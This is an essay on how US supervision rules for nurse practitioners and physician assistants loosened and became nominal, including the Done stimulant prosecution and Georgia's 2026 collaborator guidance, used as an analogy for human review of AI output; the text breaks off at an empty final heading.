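# What the loosening of nurse practitioner supervision suggests about human oversight of AI

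## Nurse practitioners, supervision rules and human oversight of AI

Nurse practitioners (NPs) and physician assistants (PAs) are American clinicians who do much of a physician's work without a medical degree. An NP is a registered nurse with graduate training who diagnoses, treats and prescribes. A PA is trained in general medicine to work with physicians. Some PAs now prefer the title "physician associate", which Duke University, where the profession started, was using in the 1970s, according to Duke University School of Medicine's *Celebrating 60 Years of the Physician Assistant Profession*. State laws placed both professions under physicians. This section uses "supervision rule" for any legal requirement that a physician oversee an NP's or PA's work, whatever the statute calls it. Over about fifty years, states and federal agencies have cut back or dropped many of these rules. This section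 calls that change "loosening", a neutral term, because nurses' groups see it as the removal of needless barriers and physicians' groups see it as a loss of protection.

Lawmakers have since written similar rules for artificial intelligence that require a person to review or approve an AI system's output, on the theory that the person will catch its errors. Supervising physicians had a comparable job, so what happened to physician supervision of nurse practitioners is some evidence of what may happen to the AI rules.

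### Two professions that began in 1965

In 1965 Loretta Ford, of the University of Colorado's nursing school, and Henry Silver, a paediatrician in its medical school, started a course to train what they called a "pediatric nurse practitioner". According to *Ground-breaking Nurse Practitioner Program turns 50* (Casey, 2015), graduates of the course checked babies, vaccinated children and counselled families in remote districts and poor city neighbourhoods. Judith Igoe, who enrolled in one of the first classes, recalled that diagnosis and treatment by anyone but a doctor "was not something people thought was legal."

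Histories often attribute the new role to a shortage of physicians, as *The Primary Care Paradigm Shift* (Ritter and Hansen-Turton, 2008) does. Ford disagreed, telling Casey that the clinics had too few doctors mainly because few doctors wanted to work there, and that nurses could plainly run well-child clinics by themselves. The disagreement still matters because a case for NP independence based on a shortage lasts only as long as the shortage, while a case based on NPs having been competent to do the work all along doesn't depend on how many doctors there are.

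In the same year, 1965, Eugene Stead, who chaired the department of medicine at Duke in North Carolina, opened a two-year course for physician assistants. The first students were four former Navy hospital corpsmen, including the subject of Duke University School of Medicine's *Kenneth Ferrell, a Pioneer of Duke's Physician Assistant Program, Passes Away*. (The professional association dates the profession from 1967, about when the first students would have graduated.) Stead wanted an assistant who could work with minimal supervision, so that physicians could leave their practices for further education. Duke University Medical Center Archives' *An Introduction to Eugene A. Stead Jr* traces the idea partly to a country doctor named Amos Johnson, who left patients in the care of an office assistant, Buddy Treadwell, while away at conferences. From the start, then, Stead intended PAs to work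 while the physician was out of town, so it is not quite right to describe the profession as one that began under close supervision and later escaped it.

Both professions are now large. The American Association of Nurse Practitioners counted 461,246 licensed NPs in 2025, up 42% from 2020 (*Data Sources and Methods for Counting Nurse Practitioners (NPs) in the U.S.*, 2025). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives a lower figure of 323,040 for May 2025, mostly because the bureau counts NPs employed in patient care and leaves out the self-employed, while the association counts every active licence. *2025 Statistical Profile of Board Certified PAs* (Jeffery, Kozikowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 201,038 board-certified PAs at the end of 2025, compared with 162,150 PAs in the bureau's survey.

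The training of the three professions differs most in hours spent with patients. Physicians complete four years of medical school and three to seven years of residency, and *Physicians and nonphysicians* (O'Reilly, 2024) puts the total at 12,000 to 16,000 hours of patient care. An NP programme usually takes two to four years and includes 500 to 750 such hours. O'Reilly writes for the American Medical Association (AMA), which campaigns against wider powers for NPs, and the comparison leaves out NPs' earlier work as registered nurses. The nursing profession's own figure is nonetheless close. The American Association of Colleges of Nursing (AACN) sets a minimum of 750 hours of direct patient care in its education standards, excluding simulation. That minimum had yet to take full effect in December 2025, when Tennyson and Coles (2025) wrote in *The march toward 750 hours* that they expected state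 boards and certifying bodies to adopt it eventually.

PAs have more training than NPs but less than physicians. Their programmes typically last 27 months, against about 38 for medical school alone, according to *PA Education*, a brief from the American Academy of Physician Associates (AAPA), and require 2,000 hours of clinical rotations, according to AAPA's *What is a PA?*. Yet many states let NPs practise independently, while nearly all still require PAs to have some supervision by a physician or collaboration with one, according to *Legal requirements for supervising non-physician clinicians*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP). Training hours therefore did not decide which profession could work without a supervisor. One likely reason for the difference is that NPs answer to state nursing boards, while PAs mostly answer to medical boards.

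### Where the rules come from

US states license clinicians, and state law determines each profession's scope of practice (the acts its members may lawfully perform) and whether a physician must be involved. Boards fill in the detail, and sometimes more than one board makes rules that affect a profession. Ritter and Hansen-Turton found in 2008 that Georgia's nursing board regulated advanced nursing while its medical board could make rules for physicians' dealings with NPs, so anyone who wanted to know what an NP could do had to read both boards' rules.

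Federal influence comes largely through money. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, and Medicaid, which federal and state governments fund together for people on low incomes, set conditions on whose work they will pay for. *Toward a Uniform Classification of Nurse Practitioner Scope of Practice Laws* (McMichael and Markowitz, 2020) starts its history of state laws in 1998 because, before then, Medicare paid for an NP's services only as "incident to" a physician's, meaning as an adjunct to care the physician was giving, and many private insurers had similar restrictions. Even if a state granted its NPs complete independence, they still needed a physician to get paid. The Balanced Budget Act of 1997 made direct payment possible.

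A supervision requirement can therefore remain in force after the law that people associate with it is repealed. AAFP points out that hospitals and other employers may add their own requirements, so a nurse practitioner can need supervision even where no law requires it.

### Restricted, reduced and full practice

AANP's *Nurse Practitioners in Primary Care* notes that NPs have some power to prescribe in all fifty states, but the conditions vary. The usual classification comes from AANP's *State Practice Environment*, a map that sorts the states into three regimes.

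Under **restricted practice**, state law requires supervision, delegation or team management by another health provider throughout an NP's career. AAFP lists Georgia in this group. An NP there may well see a patient with no physician in the room, since most states allow supervision from a distance, but the NP needs a physician's authority to diagnose and prescribe. Without it, the NP can do only what any registered nurse can, such as take a history or teach an asthmatic child to use an inhaler.

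Under **reduced practice**, the law either requires the NP to have a career-long written collaborative agreement with a physician or other provider for at least one element of the work, or limits the settings in which the NP may do it. In Kentucky, the agreement covers prescribing. According to AAFP, controlled substances are among the drugs that require one, so an NP can independently examine and diagnose a patient with back pain but needs an agreement before prescribing an opioid.

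Under **full practice**, an NP may evaluate patients, diagnose, order tests, treat and prescribe with oversight from the nursing board alone. An NP in Arizona can open a clinic, diagnose a patient with diabetes and prescribe medication without involving a physician. Some states grant this power only after a transition period of supervised work. Minnesota requires 2,080 hours in a collaborative setting, which is about a year of full-time work and nearly three times the patient-care hours in the new training standard.

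The law distinguishes these categories less clearly than their labels imply. McMichael and Markowitz see little legal difference between "supervision" and "collaboration", because under either an NP cannot treat patients without a physician's involvement. Ritter and Hansen-Turton also found that NPs' day-to-day work was much the same under both, although they thought the language of supervision and delegation implied that physicians ranked above NPs. In 2008, Hawaii required a "collegial working relationship", which meant something like collaboration. Full practice has no agreed definition either. McMichael and Markowitz count 32 states, while Cortigiano (2026), in *Nurse practitioner scope of practice by state*, reports an AANP count of 27 plus Washington, D.C. The counts probably differ partly because the AANP insists on exclusive control by a nursing board.

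### Kinds of human oversight

A human-in-the-loop rule requires a person to review or approve an AI system's output before it takes effect. People also use the phrase for weaker arrangements, but the distinction is useful because the arrangements have different costs and fail in different ways.

Under the strict version, **prior approval**, a second person reviews each decision before it takes effect. For example, if an AI system drafts the renewal of a blood-pressure prescription, the pharmacy receives nothing until a physician has signed it. A mistake that the physician notices does no harm. But somebody has to read every draft, so the work of reviewing grows with the number of drafts, and people usually want such a system because there are many drafts to write.

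With **sampled review**, a person checks some of the decisions after they have taken effect. For example, an insurer might let an AI system settle small claims while an auditor reads one in fifty the following week. This takes far less staff time than checking every decision. It comes too late to prevent the first wrong refusal, but it may reveal a pattern of errors before there are many more.

A **power to intervene** lets someone stop or cancel work without requiring them to read any of it. For example, suppose an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks and takes actions as well as answering questions) reorders stock for a warehouse overnight. A manager can halt the agent or cancel an order. Keeping this power takes almost no effort, but it is useless if the manager is asleep.

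Supervision of NPs has looked more like the second and third of these than the first. Under AAFP's guidelines, the physician authorises kinds of acts in advance, reviews the NP's work and records, and can be reached in person or electronically when the NP is seeing patients elsewhere. The physician doesn't have to approve a particular diagnosis before the patient hears it. A true human-in-the-loop rule is stricter than NP supervision. It may protect people better, which is a reason to keep it, but it also takes much more of the reviewer's time, which gives everyone who pays for that time a reason to loosen it.

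### Weakening on paper and in practice

The history of nurse practitioners bears on two separate questions about laws that require a person to review or approve an AI system's decisions. The first is whether legislators and agencies will relax the requirement. The second is whether reviewers will keep doing the work it was meant to secure for as long as it remains in force. Evidence about one is poor evidence about the other.

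A legislature can weaken the text of a supervision rule by repealing it, exempting certain drugs or settings, or ending supervision after a fixed period. Anyone can in principle check for these changes, but the work is laborious. McMichael and Markowitz had law students trace the statutes and regulations of every state over 24 years, had a second group of students review the results, and then each checked them independently.

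A supervision rule weakens in practice, even if the law stays the same, when physicians keep signing charts but stop reading them. This nominal supervision satisfies the rule on paper but rarely changes a decision. McMichael and Markowitz note in a footnote that there is no systematic evidence that providers comply with requirements such as chart review and on-site supervision. This is a large gap in the evidence, but it doesn't prove that physicians ignore the rules. Researchers at AANP warn that unmeasured differences between states in how people use and enforce practice agreements could bias their own results. Billing records are of limited help because, as Ritter and Hansen-Turton observed, practices and insurers have often entered an NP's visits and prescriptions under a physician's name and number.

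Physicians can also be more involved in practice than the law requires. Ritter and Hansen-Turton found that NPs often worked in teams with physicians even where state law required no physician involvement. Some consultation continues after a state repeals the duty to consult.

Calling any of this "erosion" assumes that the old rule did some good, which has to be shown. If a physician who read one chart in ten regularly found errors that the NP had missed, patients lost a safeguard when the reading stopped. If the physician found nothing, the rule took up two clinicians' time without helping patients. The AMA argues that wider scope of practice can raise both costs and risks to patients. Supporters of NP independence cite studies in which NPs' patients did as well as physicians' patients.

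Studies of repeal need particular care because patients may do no worse after a state drops its supervision rule for either of two reasons. Physician review may never have added much, or physicians in that state may have stopped reviewing years earlier. In the second case, the repeal changed little in practice, and the result is no evidence about review that is actually carried out. Applied to AI, the first explanation would be an argument for removing the human reviewer. If the second were correct, the value of a reviewer who actually checks the work would still be unknown.

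## What supervision rules required and what supervising physicians did

Supervision rules are public, but evidence of what physicians did under them comes mostly from surveys of nurses, with some detail from criminal cases.

### The parts of a supervision rule

Most supervision rules require a written agreement. Styrsky, Matias and Cavanaugh (2025), in *Restrictions to Care*, describe it as a binding contract that sets the limits of the nurse's practice and the physician's role. They write for the Pacific Legal Foundation, which opposes such agreements. The agreement can narrow what state law allows by restricting where nurses work, which procedures they perform or what they prescribe. Two NPs with the same licence in the same state can therefore be allowed to do different things, depending on what their physicians signed.

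States add other requirements. A physician may have to read a share of the NP's charts, meet the NP at fixed intervals, work within a set distance of the NP or supervise only a limited number of clinicians. The state may also list drugs that the NP cannot prescribe. A physician can find a mistake by reviewing charts, whereas a distance limit or a cap on numbers only makes it more likely that the physician is near enough, or has enough time, to find one. A drug list limits what the NP can prescribe even if the physician does nothing.

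Georgia has most of these. The Georgia Composite Medical Board's *IV Hydration/Therapy Position Statement* (2026) says that the physician who signs an agreement must review medical records every quarter and observe the nurse on site at least once a year. The physician's specialty must be comparable to the nurse's. The physician must also be available for immediate consultation or name a substitute who accepts the agreement's terms, and if neither is available, the nurse may not perform the delegated acts. The malpractice insurer MagMutual's *Georgia Physicians* puts the cap at eight agreements per physician, counting NPs and PAs together. A physician who supervised eight NPs would have to complete 32 quarterly reviews and at least eight site visits a year. The board's statement doesn't specify how many charts each review must cover, so the 32 reviews could take a few afternoons or several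 weeks.

Georgia physicians must also make sure that each nurse they supervise receives yearly training in pharmacology, according to the Georgia Composite Medical Board's *2026 Legislative Session* (2026), a summary of new rules. The same rules make an agreement valid on submission if it is substantially similar to an existing one, although the board's staff still read it and may rescind approval. The state is stricter in one respect with physicians who supervise PAs, requiring them to evaluate or examine, at least every three months, any patient who receives controlled substances.

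California left more to the physician and NP. *United States of America v. Ruthia He and David Brody* (2024), a U.S. Department of Justice indictment discussed below, describes the state's rule. An NP could order drugs only under written procedures developed with a physician. The procedures had to specify which drugs the NP could order and in what circumstances, how far the physician would supervise, and how the NP's competence would be periodically reviewed. The physician did not have to be present but had to be reachable by telephone while the NP examined a patient. The state mostly let the physician and NP decide how much supervision and review to require, which makes such a rule easy to satisfy on paper.

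Texas was much stricter about Schedule II drugs, which have accepted medical uses but a high potential for abuse. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Christopher Frank Lucchese* (2024), an NP there could prescribe them only in limited hospital circumstances or in hospice care for the terminally ill. For other patients, the NP could recommend a prescription, but a physician had to approve and issue it. The physician needed enough information to judge independently whether the prescription had a legitimate medical purpose, and had to document that judgement for every prescription and every change of dose.

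Meeting requirements vary just as widely. AAFP lists monthly contact between PAs and their physicians in Alaska and weekly meetings in Arizona. For NPs in Alabama, it lists only a required collaborative agreement, with the details left to the state's boards.

### Contact, chart review and fees

The best figures on what physicians did come from Martin and Alexander's *The Economic Burden and Practice Restrictions Associated With Collaborative Practice Agreements* (2019). In late 2017 they surveyed 8,701 advanced practice registered nurses in 29 states that restricted at least one type of advanced practice nurse. Four in five were NPs, and the rest were nurse midwives, nurse anaesthetists and clinical nurse specialists. About 6,270 of the 8,701 worked under at least one collaborative agreement.

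Among those with an agreement, 50% communicated with their supervising physician in person at least once a month, and 62% did so by telephone, text or email. Some 57% said the physician reviewed their medical records. Martin and Alexander conclude that agreements do little to secure regular communication or review. This is fair for the large minority who reported neither, but the survey measured in-person and telephone contact separately, so the nurses without monthly meetings did not necessarily lack monthly contact.

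In the previous month, 94% of the nurses had discussed at least one patient with a member of their physician team, and 79% had referred at least one. The doctor they consulted may not have been their supervising physician. About 40% of the nurses worked in a different facility from that physician, and for them a nearer colleague would be the obvious person to ask. Nurses seek this kind of consultation when they notice a difficulty. Chart review, which is supposed to find the difficulties they missed, was much less common.

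One in five nurses reported that they or their employer paid a fee for their agreement, and only about 4% personally paid a recurring one. Among nurses who paid the fee themselves, the median was $650 to set up an agreement and $500 a month to maintain it. Their monthly fees ranged from $4 to $4,167. Ownership made the largest difference. In private practices run by advanced practice nurses, 54% of nurses reported a fee, compared with 10% in practices run by physicians.

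After adjusting for setting and other factors, Martin and Alexander found that beginners did not pay fees more often than experienced nurses. One would expect them to if the fees were for close attention to inexperienced nurses. Of the nurses whose physicians worked elsewhere in the same town, 31% reported a fee, compared with 13% of those who shared an office with their physicians. This suggests that many fees were for a legally required signature that no physician on site could provide, though off-site physicians may also have charged for the extra trouble.

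An agreement can also end when the physician retires, moves or loses interest. About a third of the nurses who answered the question had lost a supervising physician or needed to change one. Of those, 37% said the terms of their agreements significantly restricted patient care, compared with 30% of the others. Nurses who took more than six months to find a replacement reported restrictions more often than those who found one within a week. A patient in a rural clinic could lose an NP's services because a physician the patient had never met left the state.

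Martin and Alexander worked for the national council of state nursing boards, favoured repeal and did not ask any physicians. Their data do not include how many charts physicians read or how often a review changed a patient's treatment, and the second figure would matter most. *Results of a National Survey*, which drew on more than 7,000 advanced practice nurses, found complaints about physician signature requirements and a lack of collegiality. Its respondents were a convenience sample, so it is better evidence of what nurses complained about than of how many had good reason to complain.

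Physicians' organisations have nonetheless described much the same thing. *Déjà vu all over again for American health care?* (2024), a column in the American College of Physicians' newsletter, I.M. Matters, says that more and more NPs make major clinical decisions with little or no physician supervision, and attributes this partly to physicians' workloads. The column calls for stronger physician leadership, whereas Martin and Alexander want the agreements abolished. Because they disagree about the remedy, their agreement that supervision is often slight makes the finding more credible than either source would alone.

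### Paid collaborators and Georgia's 2026 guidance

Hospitals usually supply a supervising physician for the NPs they employ, but an NP who owns a clinic has to find one. Firms have emerged that charge NPs for access to a physician who is willing to sign. The Georgia board's statement of 7 May 2026 names three such services: Collaborating MD's/DO's, APRNMatch and NP Collaborator.

The Georgia Composite Medical Board considers these arrangements unlawful. According to Georgia Recorder (2026), a 2006 state law bars a physician from being an employee of a nurse they supervise. The board reads "employee" to include a physician who receives any compensation from the nurse or the nurse's company for supervising. This applies even if the money passes through a matching firm, because the board looks at who ultimately pays. The law exempts certain institutional settings, and a similar restriction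 applies to physician assistants. The board says it wants to preserve independent medical judgement and prevent clinics from getting round the supervision requirement.

Clinic owners replied that the guidance gave them a legal duty they had no practical way to perform. "Nobody's going to consult for free," Robin Pingeton, an NP who owns a clinic, told a reporter at a protest in Atlanta on 4 June. According to WSB-TV's *Nurse practitioners say new guidance from state may end up closing down* (2026), Pingeton argued that physicians deserved payment and that nothing in the statute forbade paying them. Other protesters warned that rural clinics would close. They also asked why the board had changed its reading after 15 years, but in its statement the board presented the broad reading as the one it had generally used. The board acknowledged the concerns and promised to discuss them at its next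 meeting, but said clinicians still had to obey the law. By late June, Georgia Recorder was reporting that physicians had ended agreements or were considering it.

The board has identified a real conflict of interest, since a physician who receives $500 a month from a clinic may lose that income by objecting too often to the owner's prescribing. But the guidance removes only one version of the conflict. Georgia permits a physician to own a practice and employ an NP, and that physician profits from every patient the NP sees. The guidance burdens clinics that nurses own, whether or not their physicians read the charts. It would stop a physician from reviewing fifty records a month for a fee. Signing unread charts as an unpaid favour would comply with the rule on payment, though not with the board's demand for genuine oversight.

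### The Done prosecution

Done was a California telehealth company that charged a monthly subscription for diagnosing and treating attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Its clinicians mostly prescribed Adderall and other stimulants, which are Schedule II drugs. The case is useful here because Done had a licensed clinician at every point where the law required one.

California forbids ordinary corporations to practise medicine, to keep people without a medical licence from influencing physicians' judgement. Done therefore had a business company, led by its founder, Ruthia He, and an affiliated professional corporation that employed or retained clinicians. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *DOJ's Done Global Telehealth Prosecution Signals Expanded Criminal Risk* (2026) reports that a physician, David Brody, was the professional corporation's sole owner and Done's clinical president. NPs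 wrote prescriptions and, in states that required it, had signed agreements with collaborating physicians.

Evidence at trial showed that little of this constrained the company. The IRS's *Founder/CEO and clinical president of Digital Health Company convicted* (2025), which gives the Justice Department's account, says that Done's founder had no medical training but had the final say over clinical practices. Done limited first appointments to less than half the usual length of a psychiatric examination. It refused to pay for follow-up treatment but paid NPs up to $60,000 a month to refill prescriptions without any clinical interaction. Each month an automatic email requested the next refill, and a prescriber signed the prescription. Some patients went years without seeing a clinician, and some prescriptions were for people who had died.

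Brody's own prescribing was no more careful. According to the IRS's *Founder/CEO and clinical president of digital health company sentenced to 72 months* (2026), he prescribed 394,324 stimulant pills to 6,559 members without evaluating any of the members or opening any records. He estimated that each refill took 30 seconds.

Separate charges against two clinicians describe how Done paid NPs and used collaborating physicians. No jury has tested these allegations, as one did in the case against the founder and Brody. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Yina Elizabeth Cruz* (2024) alleges that after a first consultation, Done paid NPs based only on how many patients they wrote prescriptions for each month. An NP would have earned nothing for talking with a patient again and would have lost pay by stopping the drug.

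The charges against Christopher Lucchese concern the supervisor's role. Prosecutors allege that Lucchese, a physician licensed to prescribe in Texas, "purportedly supervised" Done's NPs and signed prescriptions regardless of medical need. They also allege that his collaborative agreements falsely described an ongoing review of clinical documentation and prescribing. Texas law required an independent, documented judgement for each such prescription. If the allegations are right, even prior approval amounted to no more than a signature. Some of the prescriptions NPs forwarded for signature were allegedly for patients the NPs had never seen either, so neither clinician knew the patient and each could point to the other's involvement.

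Several clinicians noticed the problem and objected, but they had no power to stop it. According to evidence at trial, Done dismissed or refused to hire clinicians who would not take part, and it prohibited clinicians from discharging patients. Clinical leaders warned the defendants of legal consequences. When one prescriber raised concerns about legality, Brody advised them to keep prescribing.

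On 18 November 2025 a federal jury convicted the founder and Brody of conspiring to distribute controlled substances, of four counts of distribution and of conspiring to commit health care fraud. It also convicted the founder of conspiring to obstruct justice. In July 2026 the court sentenced the founder to six years in prison and Brody to two. A grand jury had meanwhile indicted the company, and the IRS's *Digital health company and medical practice indicted in $100m Adderall distribution scheme* describes the company's alleged efforts to get round pharmacies that had stopped filling its prescriptions. The pharmacies were the check that worked, since pharmacists have their own legal duty to refuse a doubtful prescription and Done could not dismiss them.

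Done is an extreme case, and it can't show how common empty supervision is. The jury convicted the two executives of drug and fraud offences, for which poor supervision was neither necessary nor sufficient. The government had also suspended the usual requirement for an in-person examination during the COVID-19 pandemic, which removed another chance to notice that a patient was ill. Still, the case shows that a practice can have a licensed prescriber, a supervising physician and a physician owner without anyone reading the file. The U.S. Department of Justice's *South Texas primary care doctor staff sentenced unlawful prescriptions* describes a smaller and cruder example, in which two NPs and a PA had pleaded guilty after seeing patients and directing staff to fill out prescription pads that the physician had signed in advance.

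### Physicians who found errors and nurses who kept a collaborator

Some physicians do read the charts, and say that it matters. Rebekah Bernard, a family physician in Florida, told an AMA meeting that on the first day of her first job after residency, at a community health centre, her employer introduced her to an NP and a PA and told her she would be signing off their charts. Nobody had mentioned this at the interview or trained her to supervise. *Training gaps between physicians, nonphysicians are significant* (Robeznieks, 2025) reports that she then found "so many different errors of omission or mistakes" in the charts, which she put down to lack of training.

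Bernard campaigns against unsupervised practice and gave no count of the errors, so her account cannot establish how often review helps. No one checked a physician's charts in the same way, which would probably have turned up some mistakes too. But her account is direct testimony that a reviewer who reads the charts can find errors, and it is evidence against the view that physician review is always a formality.

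The psychiatrist Timothy Lesaca (2026) writes in *The shifting meaning of supervision in modern health care* that many NPs in states with full practice authority voluntarily keep a collaborating physician, though he gives no figures. He thinks they mostly want someone to share the risk, along with legitimacy and protection within institutions, and are less interested in mentorship or oversight. If he is right, voluntary collaboration shows that NPs value a physician's involvement, but it is weak evidence that the physician catches errors. The frequent case discussions in Martin and Alexander's survey are better evidence that nurses want clinical advice, although those nurses all worked in states with some restrictions.

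### Why supervision becomes nominal

The most obvious reason is that physicians lack time. A physician with a full list of patients has to read an NP's charts in the evening or instead of seeing a patient. Where there is a fee, it is often flat, so physicians earn more per hour by doing less. At $500 a month, a physician who spends half an hour on the agreement earns $1,000 an hour, and one who spends ten hours earns $50 an hour. Neither the nurse nor the patient can easily tell how much time the physician spends. Georgia's ban on payment by nurses removes the fee but doesn't give physicians more time, so a conscientious physician has less reason than before to take on the work.

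Physicians also learn to treat patients, which is different from learning to check a colleague's treatment. A reviewer has to decide which charts to pull, what a record is likely to leave out, and whether a choice is wrong or just different from the one they would have made. Bernard concluded that her medical training had prepared her well enough. Others may have judged differently, and without instruction a physician could reasonably think that a reviewer only had to confirm that each chart had a diagnosis and a signature.

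A supervising physician may also have few ways to act on a bad decision. Bernard's employer assigned her two clinicians she had not chosen. A physician in that position may be able to correct a dose but not to dismiss the prescriber or reduce the number of patients the clinic books. She can withdraw from the agreement, which in a state like Georgia stops the NP from practising. That is too drastic for ordinary use, since a physician who is uneasy about one prescription in twenty will seldom want to close a clinic over it. The Georgia physicians who withdrew in 2026 did so because they were uncertain about their own legal position.

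AAFP says that where state law requires supervision, the physician retains ultimate responsibility for the patient's care, and it warns that those who ignore the rules risk malpractice suits and board investigations. That risk can lead a physician to review more of a nurse practitioner's work or to keep a distance from it. Lesaca, who has signed many supervision agreements, recognises both responses in himself. He describes physicians as having "responsibility without authorship" because they answer for decisions they did not make about patients they may never have met. This gives them a strong reason to make sure the required signatures are in place, since an investigator will look there first. Finding out whether the patient needed the drug takes longer, and it creates a record that the physician knew of any problem.

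These explanations rest on a few people's accounts and on inferences from the incentives, but they suggest why requiring more signatures would achieve little. A reviewer of an AI system's output could be just as busy, untrained and unable to stop the work. A physician with paid hours for chart review, some say in who works at the clinic and access to the patient would be doing a different job from Lesaca's, even under an identical agreement.

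## The pressures for and against loosening

A supervision rule can stay in force for decades even if physicians barely carry it out. A legislature will change it only if someone who wants the change can reach the legislators. The pressure to loosen supervision of nurse practitioners came from rural patients, hospitals, federal agencies and the NPs themselves. Physicians' associations opposed loosening, and in some large states they have mostly won.

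### Shortage

In 1965, the year of the first NP course, Congress created Medicare and Medicaid. Many older and poorer people could now afford to see a doctor, but the number of doctors had not kept up. In *The Rise of the Nurse Practitioner*, Greenberg (2026) traces both new professions to this demand and to the lack of care in rural areas. Greenberg writes for an investment firm and offers the history as a guide to what clinical AI can expect. Loretta Ford disputed that a shortage explained the NP's origins, but in state capitols the shortage has been the most persuasive argument for loosening supervision.

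The case for loosening supervision persuades legislators partly because the rule can keep clinics out of places that have no doctors. An NP who wants to open a clinic in such a county must first find a doctor elsewhere to sign the agreement. When constituents complain, their representative has few quick remedies. Training a physician takes at least seven years after college and attracting one costs money, while dropping the rule costs the state almost nothing. Rural states were among the first to grant full practice authority, according to Greenberg, and NPs did best with legislators when they presented themselves as a way to fill gaps in care, at first for children and later in primary care generally.

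The physician shortage is still an argument for loosening supervision. The federal Health Resources and Services Administration estimates that 106 million people live in areas short of primary care and projects a shortage of 141,160 physicians by 2038, according to the National Governors Association's *Governors’ Policy Actions in Rural Health Workforce* (2026). *Scope of Practice*, which argues for looser rules and was published by the think tank American Action Forum, cites the same agency's projection of about 190,000 for 2037. A difference of nearly 50,000 between projections one year apart is a reason not to rely on either number, though both show a large shortage. The agency also expects surpluses in several non-physician professions under current scope-of-practice laws, which makes it tempting to use those professions to fill the physician shortage.

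About two-thirds of rural Medicare patients get their primary care from a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, according to AONL's bulletin for nursing leaders, *Rural Health Transformation program may lead to more full-practice authority states*. Strict rules also lead many advanced practice nurses to move to other states, Farhat (2026) reported for NPR in *Strict regulations on nurses with advanced degrees and training*.

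Opponents have sometimes denied that there was a shortage. When PAs sought more autonomy in New Jersey in 1979, the state's medical society and its nurses' association both objected. Greenberg recounts their argument that the state had enough doctors and nurses, and that a PA would not relieve a doctor who had to supervise the PA constantly. The second point is fair, but it can support either side. If supervision takes as much time as the PA saves, a state could respond by not using PAs or by no longer requiring the supervision.

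### Payment

The shortage gave legislators a reason to let NPs do more, and federal payment rules gave employers a reason too. The Rural Health Clinic Services Act of 1977 let Medicare and Medicaid pay for services that NPs and PAs provided under physician oversight at certified clinics in underserved rural areas. It was an early exception to the rule that an NP's work had to be an adjunct to a physician's. To qualify, a clinic had to employ an NP or PA, and the payments covered only services that state law allowed them to perform. States that wanted the money for their clinics therefore had a reason to recognize both professions in law.

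The Balanced Budget Act of 1997 extended payment well beyond those clinics by letting NPs bill Medicare directly in most settings from 1998, generally at 85% of the physician rate. Greenberg argues that this made it possible for NPs to run independent practices, and that it mattered beyond Medicare because private insurers often follow Medicare's lead.

Medicare pays 15% less for a visit when an NP sees the patient instead of a physician, but a clinic can still make more money with the NP, whose salary is lower by much more than 15%. Suppose a year of visits would bring the clinic $500,000 from Medicare with a physician and $425,000 with an NP. If the physician costs $300,000 a year and the NP costs $150,000 (salaries made up for this example), the clinic has $200,000 left over from the physician's work and $275,000 from the NP's. With equal numbers of visits, the clinic does better with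 the NP whenever the difference in pay is more than 15% of what the physician would have billed.

Supervision reduces that gain, because a physician reading an NP's charts is not seeing patients. Hospitals and clinic chains that employ many NPs therefore have a financial interest in lighter rules, and they are often among the largest employers in a legislator's district.

One payment rule favours supervision, however. Medicare kept the older "incident to" arrangement, under which a practice can collect the full physician rate if a physician began the patient's treatment and supervises the NP who continues it. The clinic in the example could recover up to $75,000 a year that way, so it had a reason to keep a physician involved, even if only for billing. In 2019 the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, recommended abolishing the arrangement for NPs and PAs.

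### Endorsements from outside nursing

A legislator who votes to end supervision risks blame if a patient later dies in an independent NP's care. Support from a respected body outside nursing makes the vote easier to defend. A committee of the Institute of Medicine, the country's leading advisory body on health, gave that support in October 2010. Its report, *The Future of Nursing*, recommended that advanced practice nurses be free to practise to the full extent of their education and training, and asked state legislatures to change their laws to allow it. The committee reasoned that patient safety could not explain the differences between states' rules, because the rules varied far more than nurses' training did. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a long-standing supporter of nursing, was a partner in the work and later helped pay for a national campaign to carry out the recommendations.

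The committee also asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, to look for state rules that restricted nurses without protecting patients. FTC staff wrote to several legislatures and set out their general view in March 2014 in *Competition and the Regulation of Advanced Practice Nurses*. They argued that a mandatory agreement lets physicians decide whether a competitor may enter the market, because a physician can refuse to sign or charge for signing. With fewer NPs in practice, patients have less choice and may pay more. The staff accepted that safety could justify a restriction, but wanted legislators to ask for evidence of the danger and choose the narrowest rule that would address it.

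Blair and Durrance (2023) develop the argument in *Licensing Health Care Professionals, State Action and Antitrust Policy* by considering health licensing alongside the economics of boycotts, in which competitors combine to shut somebody out. American Action Forum also complains that medical boards, often dominated by physicians, add restrictions that the legislature never enacted. The monthly fees that some NPs pay for agreements fit the FTC's account, since the NPs are paying for permission to compete.

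Physicians can reply that competition works well only when buyers can judge what they are buying. A patient with chest pain can't tell a good diagnosis from a bad one, which is why states license clinicians. So the competition argument depends on whether physician review prevents harm.

It is hard to say how many votes the endorsements changed. Greenberg finds that at least one state has granted full practice authority every year since 2011. That fits the timing of the 2010 report, but the number of NPs was also growing quickly in those years, and the Affordable Care Act of 2010 was about to extend insurance to millions more people. FTC staff could try to persuade legislators, but the agency could not strike down the laws, because federal competition law largely exempts restrictions that a state legislature enacts.

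### Political spending

*The Demand for Healthcare Regulation* (McMichael, 2017) compared health groups' political spending in state elections with the states' licensing laws. States were more likely to keep laws restricting NPs and PAs where physician groups spent more, and more likely to give both professions greater autonomy where hospital groups did. Spending by nurse groups had a smaller effect, and spending by the groups that included PAs had almost none.

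McMichael considers the results consistent with the "investment theory" of political spending, which holds that donors give money because they expect a policy in return. But the size of the effect is hard to establish because groups choose where to spend. A simple comparison would understate the effect of physicians' money if they spend most in states where they are about to lose, and overstate it if they mostly support legislators who already agree with them.

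The finding about hospitals fits the payment arithmetic, since hospitals profit from NPs whose work needs less of a physician's time. Greenberg gives much of the credit for NPs' independence to their own association, describing a cycle in which more NPs pay more dues, the dues pay for more lobbying, and successful lobbying draws more people into the profession. That may be true, but McMichael's results suggest that employers also deserve a good deal of the credit. The results may also help explain why PAs, who train for longer than NPs, have won less independence.

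Other nurses have not always fully supported NPs. In 1987 New York had about 3,000 NPs, many of them working in a legal grey area. They had spent five years seeking a bill that would let them practise under physician supervision. According to Greenberg, the bill failed after the state medical society insisted that every NP have a master's degree and the nurses' association tried to add benefits for nurses in general.

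### The Rural Health Transformation Program

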